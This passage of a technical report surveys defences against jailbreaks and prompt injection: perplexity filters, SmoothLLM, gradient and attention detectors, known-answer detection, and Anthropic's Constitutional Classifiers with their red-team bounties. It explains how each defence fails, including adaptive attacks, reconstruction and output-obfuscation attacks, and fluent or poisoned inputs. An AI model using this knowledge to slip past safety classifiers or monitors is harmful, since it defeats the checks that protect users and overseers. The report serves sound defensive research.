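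Prompt Shields also have an optional feature called Spotlighting. It rewrites documents in base-64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters, to signal to the model that it should trust them less than the user's request. Base-64 makes text about a third longer and increases the number of tokens, so it raises costs and can push a large document over the model's input limit. Microsoft also warns that the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer, which could confuse users.

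Amazon Bedrock Guardrails filters hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Developers can set a separate filter strength for each category and describe other topics to forbid. The service inspects prompts and answers, but AWS's *Create your guardrail* notes that the content filters skip the model's reasoning.

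AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* compares the service's two tiers. The Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier handles many more languages, detects attempts to extract the system prompt, and finds harmful content inside code, including comments and variable names. It also requires developers to let AWS process checks in other regions, which could be a problem for a company that must keep its data in one country.

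### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier learns what separated safe from unsafe text in its training data, and its score may mean little for text unlike any of those examples. Languages with little training data are an obvious case. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its training data, and all languages outside the top 13 together make up less than 6%. For many of those languages, it probably relies on what its base model had already learned.

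A classifier's base model affects how well it detects attacks in other languages. Meta built the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model on an encoder without multilingual training. In English, the model scores a randomly chosen attack lower than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about once in 200 comparisons, but in Meta's multilingual test it does so about once in 17. The larger model, which has a multilingual base, makes this error about once in 200 comparisons even in the multilingual test. In *Prompt Shields*, Microsoft lists eight languages on which it specifically trained and tested its hosted service, and advises customers to run their own tests for any language.

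Unusual spellings and encodings also cause trouble for classifiers because they can split a sentence into tokens that were rare or meaningless in training. The main model may still interpret the sentence correctly, so the gap in capability between filter and model is especially wide for encoded text.

A classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once. Prompt Guard 2 takes up to 512 tokens, and Microsoft's service takes up to 10,000 characters per request, according to TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*. Datta and Rajasekar say that encoders with larger windows can still miss something in the middle of a long text. They and Meta suggest splitting long inputs into segments and checking each one.

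Splitting a document into segments creates more chances for a false alarm. A 20,000-token hotel contract makes 40 segments of up to 512 tokens. If each harmless segment has a 1% chance of setting off the classifier, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. In practice the mistakes are probably correlated, since the whole contract has one style, but the agency would still need a higher threshold for long documents. Splitting also separates sentences from the context needed to understand them.

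Images are harder to cover because labelled examples are scarce. Language models can write unsafe text for training but can't produce unsafe images, and images account for only about a twelfth of Shieldstral's training samples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models can't process images. OpenAI's moderation service can, but seven of its categories work only on text and return a score of 0 for an image sent without text. A hateful picture therefore gets a hate score of 0, which looks the same as a clean result unless the developer checks which input types the score covers.

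### Text normalisation and retraining

Text normalisation converts different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form before the classifier reads it. It can replace alternative versions of a letter with the usual one, remove invisible characters, and collapse extra spaces. Meta took a similar approach in Prompt Guard 2, changing how the model splits text into tokens so that odd spacing and broken-up words have less effect. For encoded text, AWS recommends several layers of defence, including a filter for prompts that ask the model to encode its output.

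Normalisation can also damage ordinary text. Stripping accents turns the Spanish word *año* ("year") into *ano* ("anus"), so a traveller's question about New Year's Eve in Madrid may trigger a sexual-content filter. Developers can reduce this risk by making only clearly safe changes, or by scoring both the original and normalised versions and sending the prompt for review if the results disagree. It may also help to give the main model the normalised version, so that it reads the same text as the classifier.

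Normalisation doesn't help with a new kind of request written in ordinary words, so the developer has to retrain the classifier on new examples. A modest number can help. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier moderation model raised its average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Those examples paired sentences about real groups of people with the same sentences about random objects, such as a black blanket, so the model had to learn more than the wording of an insult.

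The choice of training examples also determines what the classifier learns by accident. If most training prompts in some language were attacks, the classifier could learn to treat the language itself as a sign of an attack. Astroware tries to prevent this by including both safe and harmful prompts in each of HaloGuard's 46 training languages. It also keeps attacking the model to find new training examples.

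A model that takes a written policy as input can be quicker to correct, since the developer only has to edit the text. OpenAI often applies stricter policies when it launches a new model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in practice.

Any update to a classifier can change its scores, including those of harmless prompts. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that developers who rely on particular scores may need to recalibrate. If the travel agency blocks every prompt that scores above 0.8 for violence, it should rerun a set of labelled prompts after each upgrade, because the same threshold may block different customer messages.

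## Statistical and internal signs of an adversarial input

Some detectors look for signs of manipulation in a prompt instead of checking it against a list of forbidden topics. Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant about breakfast and then adds twenty tokens of jumbled punctuation and half-words. The jumble is suspicious even though nothing in the prompt is forbidden. These detectors differ in how much access to a model they need and how much work they add.

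| Detector | Sign of an attack | Access needed | Extra work per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The text is very improbable | Token probabilities from any language model | One pass through a model, which can be small |
| Smoothing | Small changes to the prompt alter the answer | Permission to query the protected model, plus a judge of its answers | Several complete answers |
| Gradient comparison | The prompt affects a model's parameters as known harmful prompts do | The parameters of some language model | One pass forwards and one backwards |
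| Attention tracking | The model's attention moves away from its instructions | Attention weights inside the protected model | No extra pass, but more memory |
| Known-answer detection | A model fails a simple test when it reads the text | Permission to query a second model | One short answer |

### Perplexity filtering

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one measure of how improbable the model finds a text. For a text *x* of *t* tokens,

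PPL(*x*) = exp[ −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over all *t* tokens. Suppose a model reads a four-token question about breakfast and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, so the perplexity is 0.0025^(−1/4), or about 4.5. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time. If four tokens of jumble have probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. A filter with a threshold of 400 would let the question through and flag the jumble.

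Researchers proposed filtering prompts by perplexity in 2023, soon after others had shown that an optimisation program could find strings that make a model answer forbidden requests. The program chooses tokens for their effect on the model, regardless of whether they are readable. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 such prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

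Many of those ordinary prompts were very short, while the added strings made the attacks long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test data, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were in ordinary English and had ordinary perplexity.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter would flag an added string but not the request itself. Across five models, at most 1% of the machine-made attacks got through. The filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, ranging from 3% to 11% depending on the model.

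Jain and colleagues also tried checking ten tokens at a time, because a long prompt can dilute a short jumble. If 100 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 10 and the next ten have a perplexity of 1,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 15. Checking in windows exposes the jumble but, like splitting a document for a classifier, causes more false alarms. The average false positive rate rose to 9%, which would mean about 900 false alarms a day for a travel agency with 10,000 legitimate daily prompts. They thought this was far too many to block, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

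Legitimate text can be improbable for many reasons. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity for program code, mathematics, misspellings and text in languages other than English. A model trained on little Icelandic can't predict the next Icelandic word well, and no model can predict a booking reference. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives the sentence "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, but misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. The best simple threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was 997, so a filter using it would flag the misspelled sentence.

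Measuring perplexity with a newer, multilingual model might reduce these false alarms, but the developer would need to choose a new threshold because perplexities from different language models are not comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes flagging individual tokens, using the surrounding tokens as context. This could at least show a reviewer which part of the prompt looks odd.

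Later tests confirm that the filter works against little besides gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on Google's Gemini models, it worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. Running the filter can require almost no extra computation, because a model computes token probabilities anyway.

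Attackers who plant text in documents can also keep the documents' perplexity within the normal range. *Someone Hid It* (2026) altered documents in search collections of about 50,000 each. Every altered document's perplexity rose, but none scored above the highest original in its collection, and most scored below the top 100. A filter strict enough to remove most of the altered documents would also discard more than 100 genuine ones. *MemPoison* (2026) found a similar trade-off in filtering what an AI agent saves to its long-term memory. Strict thresholds stopped some older attacks, but they couldn't stop more natural-looking entries without making the agent noticeably less useful.

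*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that a second language model can write jailbreaks that read like ordinary conversation, so they no longer have to come from a program that produces gibberish.

### Altering the prompt and taking a vote

Machine-made adversarial strings are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10% of the characters in such a string could cut its success rate to below 1%. A harmless question usually still makes sense after a few typos, so making small changes to an input can help tell the two apart.

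SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, because SmoothLLM doesn't identify which part of the prompt, if any, is an attack. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as forbidden or acceptable. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let α be the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer to one altered copy of an attack. With *N* copies, where *N* is odd, the probability that most answers are acceptable is

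P = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*)

where *t* runs from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. If α is 0.8, one copy gives an acceptable answer 80% of the time, and a vote among nine does so 98% of the time. But if α is only 0.4, the same vote succeeds just 27% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. Voting helps only if a typical altered copy already defeats the attack.

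To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least *k* of its characters change. The attack prompts they used for one model averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, and on average about nine of them are in the attack string. That is usually enough to make the attack fail if *k* is 5.

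The researchers call this a simplifying assumption, and it is reasonable for a fragile string. A fluent request keeps its meaning through many typos, so there may be no small *k* at which it fails. Their results fit this explanation. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of one string-based attack to below 1%. Against fluent prompts written by a second language model, it only halved the success rate on two of the three models with reported figures, but cut it by a factor of 29 on the third, GPT-3.5.

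*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that the guarantee also assumes a reliable judge. A perfect judge would make the vote almost unnecessary, because the provider could give the model the original prompt and withhold any forbidden answer. Voting is more useful with a crude judge that can only recognise refusals. If the model refuses most of the altered copies, the software returns a refusal. But some crude judges mistake a model's complaint that a garbled question makes no sense for a successful jailbreak, so altering the prompt too heavily can make the defence look worse.

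The model must answer each copy separately. If the travel assistant's typical answer costs half a cent, using ten copies raises the cost of 10,000 questions a day from $50 to $500. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) puts the requirement at 10 to 50 passes through the model per query. Fewer copies can still help. With two, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of a string-based attack on the open model Vicuna from 98% to between 14% and 40%, depending on how it altered the characters.

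The software also can't stream an answer before the vote, and an assistant that makes bookings must hold back its actions until then, or ten copies could make ten bookings. Adding typos also reduced Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3% when Robey and colleagues used 20 copies and changed 5% of the characters.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this an unfavourable trade-off and instead changes the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning. This avoids typos, but such methods need another language model to paraphrase prompts or judge answers. *Smoothed Embeddings* warns that the second model adds considerable computation and may also need defending. Kawasaki and Lee doubt that character changes would do much against indirect injections, since an instruction written in meaningful sentences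 may survive them better than a fragile string.

### Gradients and attention

Detectors can also look inside a model, for example at its gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, normally calculated during training, that shows how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its error on some text. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, calculated gradients for prompts paired with the reply "Sure". They found that harmful prompts produced similar gradients in certain parts of the model, while harmless prompts produced different ones.

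They needed only four reference prompts, two harmful and two harmless. They divided the gradients of a Llama 2 model into about 2.5 million slices and kept those in which the harmful prompts resembled each other but not the harmless ones. To check a new prompt, GradSafe compares its gradient with the harmful reference in each of these slices, using cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

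Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. GradSafe averages the similarities and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, GradSafe found 67% of the unsafe prompts, and 75% of its flags were correct. Llama Guard, also built on Llama 2, found 40%, and 74% of its flags were correct. On a set of short prompts designed to expose excessive caution, GradSafe did slightly worse than GPT-4, which the researchers had simply asked whether each prompt was safe.

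GradSafe uses harmful requests as its references, so it is closer to a content classifier than a perplexity filter is. It doesn't need access to the model it protects, because a developer can run it on an open model placed in front of a closed one. GradSafe takes little effort to set up, but *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found it ineffective against an attack designed with GradSafe in mind.

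Other detectors use a model's internal computations as it processes a prompt. Some are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, and others examine its attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports a "distraction effect", in which an injected instruction draws some heads' attention away from the original instruction.

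To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, added a simple injection to each, and compared the model's attention with and without it. In one Llama 3 model, only about 0.3% of the heads passed their test. The detector then calculates a focus score, which in the code they released is the average across these heads of

attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

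Suppose the travel assistant has to summarise an email, and one attention head gives a weight of 0.3 to that instruction and 0.1 to the email. Its score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the email contains an injection and the weights swap, the score falls to 0.25. A low average score across heads suggests that the model is following the email instead of the original instruction.

Hung and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Attention Tracker scored 0.97 to 1.00 on two data sets across five small open models. The researchers said it would work on new kinds of data without retraining and that the length of the data made little difference.

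Kawasaki and Lee tested both claims on the same five models. On one of the original data sets, made up of short prompts, they also got an average AUROC of 0.97. On tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect injections against AI agents, the average fell to 0.57, close to guessing. One model scored 0.39, so it tended to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks. They used only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large.

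The agent tasks were much longer, and the focus scores of attacked and harmless inputs largely overlapped. In one model, about 42% of the heads paid more attention to the original instruction when an attack was present. Attention Tracker ignores these heads because it assumes attacks always reduce attention to the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee built a version that uses all the heads, each with its own weight. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on similar tasks, but only 0.62 after training on the original synthetic sentences. A developer would therefore need to train the detector on examples from the kind of agent it will protect.

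Attention Tracker runs in a single pass but needs extra memory, because standard fast software doesn't store all the attention weights. Storing them raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. Kawasaki and Lee think a better implementation could reduce this, since the detector uses only the last token's weights. Developers who rent a closed model can't use the detector unless the provider shares those weights or the focus score.

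### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses a model's vulnerability to prompt injection to detect injected instructions. Before the travel assistant reads an email from a hotel, the agency's software gives the email to a separate detection model, with instructions to repeat a random code and ignore the text that follows. The email passes if the model returns the code. If the model returns something else instead, such as a limerick, the email probably contains an instruction, and the software flags it. The agency doesn't need access to either model's internals.

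*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this the most effective of the detectors it compared, while perplexity filters missed many injections. However, its accuracy depends heavily on the detection model. Hung and colleagues tested it with five models and got AUROC scores from 0.27 to 0.99 on one data set and from 0.45 to 0.70 on another. An ordinary model may repeat the code even when the email contains an injection, or fail to repeat it when the email is harmless.

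*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improves detection by making the detection model more vulnerable to injections, so that it is more likely to fail the test when one is present. In each round of training, an optimiser adjusts the injected text so that the detection model still repeats the code while the main model carries out the injected task. The researchers then train the detection model to fail the test on those texts and pass it on clean ones. This is a minimax problem, in which the detector's training minimises the highest score the attacker can reach.

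The researchers tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as summarising text and detecting spam, and against nine existing attacks. It flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of injections. Ordinary known-answer detection had false positive rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of injections made by optimisation. DataSentinel also did well against three attacks that the researchers adapted to it when the injected task differed from the intended one, but it was weaker when the tasks were the same. For example, if the assistant's job is to rate hotels from their reviews, an attacker can plant a review to try to change the rating without including any instruction, so the detection model has no injected instruction to follow.

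Two later studies found much more serious failures. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) tested DataSentinel with inputs adapted to this kind of detector. DataSentinel caught fewer than 13% of them for six of the seven injected tasks and 53.5% for the other, summarisation. The lowest rate the paper highlights is 1.5%. On existing attacks, DataSentinel was only about one percentage point better than the same model without the special training. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the design is flawed because a detector that readily obeys injected text lets that text influence the test result, and training the model to be more obedient makes this worse.

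Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a wider test of defences against adaptive attackers. They tried to switch a model between sentiment analysis and spam detection while DataSentinel checked the input. They got past the detector in every case, and the model performed the injected task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

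## Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer together

The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic published the first generation in January 2025 and the second in January 2026, and paid outsiders to attack both. The first generation judged the prompt and the answer separately, but attackers found ways to divide the harm between them, so the second judges them together.

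### The first generation

Sharma, Tong and colleagues developed the method that Astroware adapted for HaloGuard (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). It starts with a constitution that lists the content to forbid and the content to allow. In their chemistry example, the model may explain high-school chemistry and list common medications, but may not help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote prompts and answers for every category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless text from contractors to reduce false positives. To cover a new danger, developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

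The researchers used the data to train two classifiers. The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt, much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier reads only the answer and produces a new score after every token. Each score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can cut off a streamed answer as soon as a score passes the threshold.

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, run through the company HackerOne. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually describes it as "over 3,000 hours". A language model graded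 each answer against a checklist of details drawn from an unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports contained even half of the unguarded model's detail on all ten questions.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and a filter that refuses so many requests is much easier to make robust. The grading checklist also probably overstated how much dangerous detail people had obtained, since many of the best-scoring reports relied on very long answers or on questions reworded until they were nearly harmless. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error caused it by letting through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

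Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

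Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a public test in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours over a week trying to get past the classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

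Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They could quickly learn from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them. Even so, the challenge showed that a determined group could break the system within days.

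### Harm split between the prompt and the answer

In the earlier example of a provider that forbids its model to reveal how films end, a user might describe a murder mystery and ask who did it, and the model might answer, "The gardener." An output classifier that receives only those two words can't tell whether they reveal an ending or say who planted the roses. Nobody has disguised the answer, but its meaning depends on the question, which the classifier doesn't see.

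Attackers can create the same gap deliberately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first generation. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters the forbidden request through the prompt in harmless-looking pieces, and the model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model words its answer so that it looks harmless, and sometimes only someone who has read the prompt can tell that it isn't.

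Sharma and colleagues had anticipated the second problem. They trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a disguised answer, so the output classifier depended on the input classifier to catch these attempts. An attacker who got such a prompt past the input classifier could receive an answer that the output classifier could not interpret.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the same kind of gap. Government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks that used obfuscation tailored to Anthropic's defences, and Anthropic changed its filters in response.

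Disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but this fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Somebody who extracts weapons instructions this way may therefore get bad ones. But the large difference between the two attacks suggested to the researchers that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

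### The exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It first assesses the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it, including the prompt. In the film example, it would receive the question about the murderer along with "The gardener."

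This helps with both weaknesses. A model that reassembles a scattered request often does so visibly at the start of its answer, so an attack hard to recognise in the prompt can become obvious a few tokens later. Coded wording is also easier to recognise next to the prompt that set up the code. The researchers gave their existing type of input classifier the answer as well, with no special training. This cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, because a larger model had to read the answers.

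The measure of robustness was the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" that red-teamers found per thousand queries. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old system, or 0.01871 per thousand. They found two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, or 0.00885 per thousand. Four of the attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the red-teamers' own reports. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

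The rate fell by more than half, but the new rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four on average. If the new classifier were no better than the old ones, there would be roughly a one in five chance of finding two or fewer. This calculation treats queries as independent, which overstates how much the test shows, because one person may send thousands of queries while refining a single attack.

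The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because the earlier study found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. That seems plausible for two Anthropic models with similar safety training, though the researchers didn't test it directly.

### The two-stage cascade

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one, much as OpenAI does with its reasoning models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as

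cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. They leave out harmful traffic because there is so little of it.

In the cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If a second-stage check costs 1 unit, the average exchange costs

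1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of those 0.43 units, or 77%. Even reducing the second stage's share to zero would cut the total by only 23%, so further savings had to come from the first stage.

The complete cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from updating the second-stage classifier and improving the software around it, which cut compute to a third even without the first stage.

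A cascade can also reduce false alarms. The first stage doesn't refuse anything, so a student's chemistry question can trigger it and still get an answer if the second stage finds nothing wrong. Developers can therefore set the first threshold low. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker only has to make the weaker first-stage classifier confident that a prompt is harmless, because the second stage never checks what the first lets through. Their cascades sometimes outperformed the strong classifier alone on a fixed set of tests because the two classifiers made different mistakes, but the researchers caution that this advantage might disappear against an attacker who targets the first stage.

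In the bug bounty, red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade, or 0.00878 per thousand. The rate is almost the same as for the exchange classifier, but the larger number of queries makes this result better evidence of an improvement over the first generation. At the first generation's rate, red-teamers would have found ten or eleven. No single jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions.

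But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants can do under its rules, so it can miss what a better-equipped team would find.

### Linear probes

The cheapest first stage uses calculations that the guarded model has already made. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the later layers use and the software then discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

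*p* = σ(*W* · *ψₜ* + *b*)

Here *ψₜ* holds the activations at token *t*, *W* holds the weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the total *z*, called the logit, into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88.

A probe needs very little computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

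A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average logit over a sliding window of *M* tokens:

*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋ₘ₊₁*) / *M*

They used a window of 16 tokens. Suppose 15 have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. Without smoothing, the outlier gets a probability of 0.9997 and the system stops the answer. With smoothing, the average logit is (8 − 30)/16 = −1.4, which gives a probability of about 0.2, and the answer continues. If all 16 tokens had a logit of 2, the average would still be 2, so smoothing preserves a consistent signal. Longer windows eventually made the probe worse. In use, the software replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

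The training labels caused another problem, because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same plot summary, but one goes on to reveal the ending. One label is "harmful" and the other is "harmless", so ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared summary, which is harmless in both cases. The researchers avoided this by weighting each token's error by

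*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄ₛ*/τ)

where the sum covers all the scored tokens, *s*, in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high logits. They set τ to 1. If three tokens have smoothed logits of −3, −1 and 2, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%. The probe can thus call the plot summary harmless at almost no penalty, provided it recognises the ending when it comes. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting severely penalises any confident false alarm. That suits a streaming filter, because one false alarm is enough to cut off the answer.

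Attacks succeeded against the best probe about 1.4% of the time on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. The probe almost matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. It worked best with activations from every layer.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two ordinary classifiers, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mix using the same data they tested it on, which tends to inflate results. The inflation was probably small, since a plain average of the two did nearly as well.

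Researchers are less sure how well probes resist direct attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal activations is much harder than manipulating its output. An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised the possibility that a probe might be less robust because it is part of the model under attack. Neither source reports a test in which people attacked a probe alone, so the published results don't settle the question.

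### The combined system

The final system runs a probe on every exchange while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 also judges the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, marking it as suspicious, while the classifier gives it −3, marking it as harmless. The combined logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 0.44, compared with 0.88 from the probe alone. Whether the system refuses depends on its threshold.

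The probe uses almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the formula gives an average of about 0.055 units of computation per exchange, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This eightfold reduction matches the one Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. The reduction is about 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

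| System | Model guarded in testing | Cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for comparison | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier combined | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

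Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries on the combined system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This result doesn't show that the system is more robust than the cascade, because at the cascade's discovery rate, the expected number of discoveries in that many queries is between one and two. The evidence that the combined system costs less is much stronger.

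Over a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, which had a rate of 0.38% in the 2025 study. The drop is only about a third when measured against the version of the first generation that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt, which refused 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more harmless queries than the cascade without probes, but used much less compute.

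The bounty rules also changed between rounds. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made red-teamers more effective, so the rates may understate the improvement. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that got fewer questions answered, which could have discouraged people from reporting an attack that worked on six of the eight. The net effect is hard to judge.

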